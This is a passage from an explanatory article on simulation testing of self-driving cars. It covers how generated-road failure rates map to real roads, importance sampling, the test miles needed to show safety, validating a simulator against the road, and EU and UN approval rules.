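or about 3.1 in 10,000. A generator that built only sharp bends would report a failure share of 30%, nearly a thousand times the overall rate. One that mixed in gentle bends might report 10%, but the car's risk would be the same. If sharp bends were ten times rarer on real roads, the overall rate would fall to about 4 in 100,000, although every simulated result stayed the same.

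Failures also differ in severity. The car probably takes sharp bends slowly, so suppose that one in 10,000 departures there causes a serious injury, compared with one in 50 elsewhere:

| Invented example | Lane departures per million sections | Serious injuries per departure | Serious injuries per million sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp bends | 300 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.03 |
| All other sections | 10 | 1 in 50 | 0.20 |
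| Total | 310 | | 0.23 |

Sharp bends now account for 97% of the lane departures but only 13% of the injuries. An engineer who wanted to prevent injuries would start with the other road sections, which a search for sharp bends leaves out.

Tests that overrepresent sharp bends can still help to estimate the overall failure rate, through a correction called importance sampling. Suppose that sharp bends make up 500 of 1,000 simulated sections but only 1 in 1,000 sections of real road. They are then 500 times as common in the tests as on the road, so each failure on a sharp bend counts as 0.002 of a failure. The expected 150 failures add up to 0.3, and dividing by 1,000 tests gives a rate of 3 in 10,000, close to the true value.

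The correction requires the tester to know, at least approximately, how likely the generator was to produce each road. This is fairly easy to work out for a random generator but much harder for a genetic algorithm, because its roads depend on how the car drove on earlier ones. Sorting the results into a feature map and weighting each cell by its exposure wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the search may also favour the harder roads within each cell.

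### Common faults and rare ones

Finding more faults doesn't necessarily make a car much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study by Adams of large IBM software systems, in which over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs". Each caused a failure on average once in 5,000 years of operation, so removing one would make little difference to users.

Software testers distinguish debug testing, which looks for faults, from acceptance testing, which measures whether the software is good enough to use. Generated road tests are a form of debug testing, while ordinary driving is closer to acceptance testing. But ordinary driving also reveals faults, and Zhao and colleagues show mathematically that neither approach is always better at making the software safer.

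Their argument depends on how common the faulty situation is. Suppose that a tester can afford 1,000 tests. One option is to draw road sections at random, in their real proportions. Another is to divide the tests equally among 20 types of road. Here are two more invented faults:

| | Fault in sharp bends | Fault in gentle bends |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real road sections | 0.1% | 60% |
| Failures on those sections | 30% | 0.1% |
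| Failures per million real sections | 300 | 600 |
| Chance of finding it with random sections | 26% | 45% |
| Chance of finding it with an equal split | almost 100% | 5% |

The equal split gives each type of road 50 tests. By chance, sharp bends would get far fewer and gentle bends would get about 600. A tester who used only the equal split would almost certainly fix the first fault but probably miss the second, which causes twice as many failures. A generator that built only sharp bends could never find the second fault.

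There is evidence from industry that searches help with debugging. In *Experience Paper*, Gladisch, Heinz and colleagues (2019) applied search-based testing to several automated driving functions at the car parts supplier Bosch. They found relevant errors and gave the developers useful feedback, but needed better tools for writing specifications, the precise statements of what the software should do. The out-of-bounds criterion is a single rule, but a company that also wants to test braking, comfort or right of way has to write many more. All the authors worked for Bosch, so they were judging their own company's work, though they had little reason to invent the difficulty with specifications.

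### Generated roads and real ones

Road engineers limit how sharply a road may bend. For a road designed for 80 km/h, with typical values for banking (6%) and sideways friction (0.14), their formula gives a minimum radius of 252 m. The competitions allowed bends with a radius as small as 14.3 m, and their 200 m by 200 m map was too small to fit a quarter turn with a radius of 252 m.

Mountain passes, slip roads and residential streets do have much tighter bends, but cars usually approach them slowly, sometimes after a warning sign. In the competitions, one speed limit applied to the whole road. A car that fails on a tight bend in these tests has misjudged its speed, its steering or both, so the fault may be real. How much the fault matters depends on how often the car would meet such a bend at that speed on real roads.

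One remedy is to take the roads from maps. SALVO, by Nguyen, Huber and Gambi, generates tests from existing maps. In *Automated testing for self-driving cars using real-world roads*, Roseboom (2022) started a search from roads in Google Maps and altered them by adding, moving or removing points. With BeamNG.AI driving, the search found more than twice as many failures on average as a genetic algorithm that started from random roads. The failures were slightly more diverse, but the roads were more complex and took longer to process.

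Realistic starting roads can therefore make a search more effective, but once altered, they no longer match any real road. Roseboom also had to convert each road's coordinates to fit the simulator's grid, and if this shrank a road, its bends became tighter. Even with exact copies of real roads, a tester would need to know how much traffic uses each one, since a quiet mountain pass and a busy motorway may each appear once on the map.

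Maps can also supply the junctions that the competition rules exclude. In *Automatic Map Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) extracted the features of junctions from detailed maps and used those features to generate new junctions. They tested the method with Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. The generated maps were smaller than the originals but kept their variety, judging by how much of Apollo's code ran and how the car moved.

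### Test drivers and deployed software

Neither BeamNG.AI nor DAVE-2 represents the software in current robotaxis. In March 2026, Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues still used only BeamNG.AI in their analysis of failing tests.

A test driver that fails often provides plenty of data for comparing generators, but its failures are weak evidence of how safe other cars will be on real roads. BeamNG.AI and DeepDriving failed in different kinds of bend, so a commercial system may handle the roads where BeamNG.AI fails and fail on others.

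Researchers also test more realistic software. The lidar-based driver in Lambertenghi and colleagues' Volkswagen was Autoware Mini, a Python version of the open-source driving system Autoware. Autoware Mini also drives a Lexus at the University of Tartu. In *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026) tested Apollo and FrenetiX, an open-source program that plans a car's path. Gambi also co-wrote AsFault, which suggests that researchers in this field have broadened their work.

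These studies varied the sensor data, the traffic or the junctions rather than the bends of a single road. They show that automated tests can handle larger driving systems, but not how often Apollo or Autoware would leave its lane on a competition's roads. Newer neural networks such as Alpamayo 1.5 have also failed at turns in simulation. Trouble with bends therefore isn't limited to old designs, but these results don't give a failure rate for any car in service.

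### Adding traffic

Tests on an empty road can't show whether a car gives way at a junction or brakes for a pedestrian. Most tests with traffic put one self-driving car among vehicles that follow a script or a simple model. Cavaleri and colleagues object that self-driving cars on real roads react to one another. In their example, a self-driving car avoids a scripted vehicle. When both vehicles are self-driving and have the same starting points and destinations as before, each adjusts to the other and they collide.

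The program EVITA uses a genetic algorithm to choose the vehicles' starting positions, speeds and destinations, and the timing of traffic lights. It records an interaction when another vehicle, a traffic light or a road sign probably caused a car to change its planned path. The search favours scenarios with many different interactions among few vehicles. EVITA produced a greater variety of interactions than DoppelTest, an earlier program for testing several self-driving cars together.

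This makes the tests more like real driving, but EVITA also searches for unusual situations. A tester would have to weight EVITA's results by exposure, as with a road generator's results, and it is harder to measure how often three cars interact in a particular way than how often a road bends sharply.

### Test miles

The most direct way to estimate risk is to drive ordinary routes and count the crashes. US figures for 2024 work out at about one road death per 85 million miles. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the chance of driving $m$ miles without one is $e^{-\lambda m}$. To show with 95% confidence that a car is no more dangerous than the average, this chance must be at most 5% for a car at the average rate. That gives

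$$m = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

or about 255 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need between 11 and 12 years.

Proving that a car is safer than average takes longer, because even a safer car will have some fatal crashes. If its true rate of fatal crashes were half the average, it would need to drive about 890 million miles to have a roughly even chance of proving it was safer. Wachenfeld and Winner put the distance for such a comparison at almost 8 billion km, according to *SceML* (2021), which presents a tool for describing test scenarios. These totals depend heavily on the human death rate used for comparison and on how much safer the car really is.

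Kalra and Paddock published a well-known calculation of this kind in 2016. According to Zhao and colleagues' summary, the distances are so large that developers also need other methods. The calculation assumes that the car's failure rate stays constant, but a software update may change that rate.

Testers could measure lane departures on real roads much faster than deaths. By the same formula, 3,000 miles without a departure would show with 95% confidence that departures happen less than once every 1,000 miles. Testers would still have to estimate how many departures lead to injury.

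### Checking a simulator's failure rate against the road

A simulator can cover millions of miles quickly, but its failure rate is useful only if it is close to the real one. Zhao and colleagues propose a test for this. The tester estimates the failure rate from a limited number of real drives, $\hat\theta^r$, and from simulated ones, $\hat\theta^s$. The simulator passes if

$$\Pr\left(|\hat\theta^s - \hat\theta^r| < \epsilon\right) > 1 - \alpha$$

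where $\epsilon$ is the largest acceptable difference and $1 - \alpha$ is the required confidence. They illustrate the test with invented counts of near misses, an acceptable difference of 2 percentage points and a required confidence of 95%:

| Stage | Near misses on the road | Near misses in simulation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First comparison | 17 of 500 (3.4%) | 45 of 2,000 (2.25%) | 83% |
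| More simulated drives | 17 of 500 (3.4%) | 102 of 4,000 (2.55%) | 91% |
| Improved simulator | 17 of 500 (3.4%) | 58 of 2,000 (2.9%) | just over 95% |

Running more simulations helped a little, but the simulator passed only after the tester improved it. In the last step of the example, the tester ran 50,000 drives in the improved simulator and got a failure rate of 2.83%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.7% to 3.0%.

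That interval is much too narrow to represent what the tester knows about real driving. It excludes the 3.4% failure rate measured on the road, and the 500 real drives alone are compatible with rates from about 1.8% to 5.0%. The extra simulations make the estimate of the simulator's failure rate more precise, but they don't reduce the possible gap between the simulator and the road. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the tester would also need evidence about the quality of the simulator's physics and development.

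Rare failures also make it hard to check a simulator against real roads. In the first example above, the car left its lane on 3.1 in 10,000 sections. At that rate, a sample of 500 real sections would contain no departures 86% of the time, so a simulator that never produced a failure could appear to match the road perfectly. Even if the simulated and real failure rates agree, the failures may occur in different situations, which is a serious problem for an engineer who wants to fix them.

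Zhao and colleagues add that a real hazard missed in simulation can be catastrophic, whereas a simulated failure that never happens on the road may be tolerable. Their test treats both kinds of error alike, and they suggest changing this.

### What regulators require

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's conditions for fully automated vehicles. The original text covers transport within a predefined area, fixed routes between two hubs, and automated parking. The regulation is still in force with amendments, and the current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026.

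Under the 2022 text, authorities assess a driving system in several ways. They check the manufacturer's safety concept and safety management, test the vehicle in the most relevant traffic scenarios, and require reports once it is in service. Manufacturers may use simulation as evidence, but they must first show that it is credible. The assessment covers five properties:

- what the simulation can do, and the risks of using it
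- how accurately it reproduces measured data
- how sound its data and algorithms are
- what training and experience its users need
- how well it suits the vehicle and its operating conditions

The manufacturer must list the scenarios used to check the simulation and justify the permitted difference between simulated and real results. If a model contains random elements, the manufacturer must measure how much its results vary and be able to repeat a run exactly. The assessment determines the conditions in which the simulation may support an approval.

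These conditions would be hard to meet with the usual research set-up for generated road tests. The physical-car studies didn't use generated roads, so there are no measurements to justify a permitted difference, and some simulated tests pass on one run and fail on another. A manufacturer who wanted to use similar tests as evidence for approving a car would have to fill these gaps, since the competitions were never meant to provide such evidence.

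A road generator could still be used in the process. Manufacturers must create further scenarios for reasonably foreseeable critical situations that the regulation doesn't list, and document their method. These scenarios must come from the operating conditions the manufacturer designed the system for, so a generator for a shuttle on a fixed urban route would have to build roads like those on the route.

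The regulation defines an unreasonable risk as one higher than that of manually driven vehicles in comparable situations. A footnote gives $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation as a possible criterion, but manufacturers may justify other measures. If driving were the only evidence, showing with 95% confidence that a car meets this criterion would take about 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for a hundred cars driving day and night.

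The UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the rules include common safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles.

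The regulation has two versions. One, UN Regulation No. 185, sets uniform conditions for approving vehicles. The other is a Global Technical Regulation under an agreement that includes the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country in this agreement is expected to start bringing all or part of such a regulation into its national rules, and has to explain why if it can't.

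Under the Global Technical Regulation's "multi-pillar" approach, manufacturers must combine virtual, track and real-world tests, and monitor their vehicles after deployment, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks vehicle rules. They must also present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. The draft didn't prescribe a single performance threshold, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). No particular number of passed road tests would therefore be enough for approval.

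GlobalAutoRegs reports that an amendment proposed in June 2026 would require manufacturers to document the purpose and limits of each simulation toolchain. Regulators also want to extend virtual testing to other vehicle rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026), participants at a May 2026 workshop mostly favoured using the automated driving rules as the starting point, but still had to agree on levels of credibility, the treatment of uncertainty, and safety margins.
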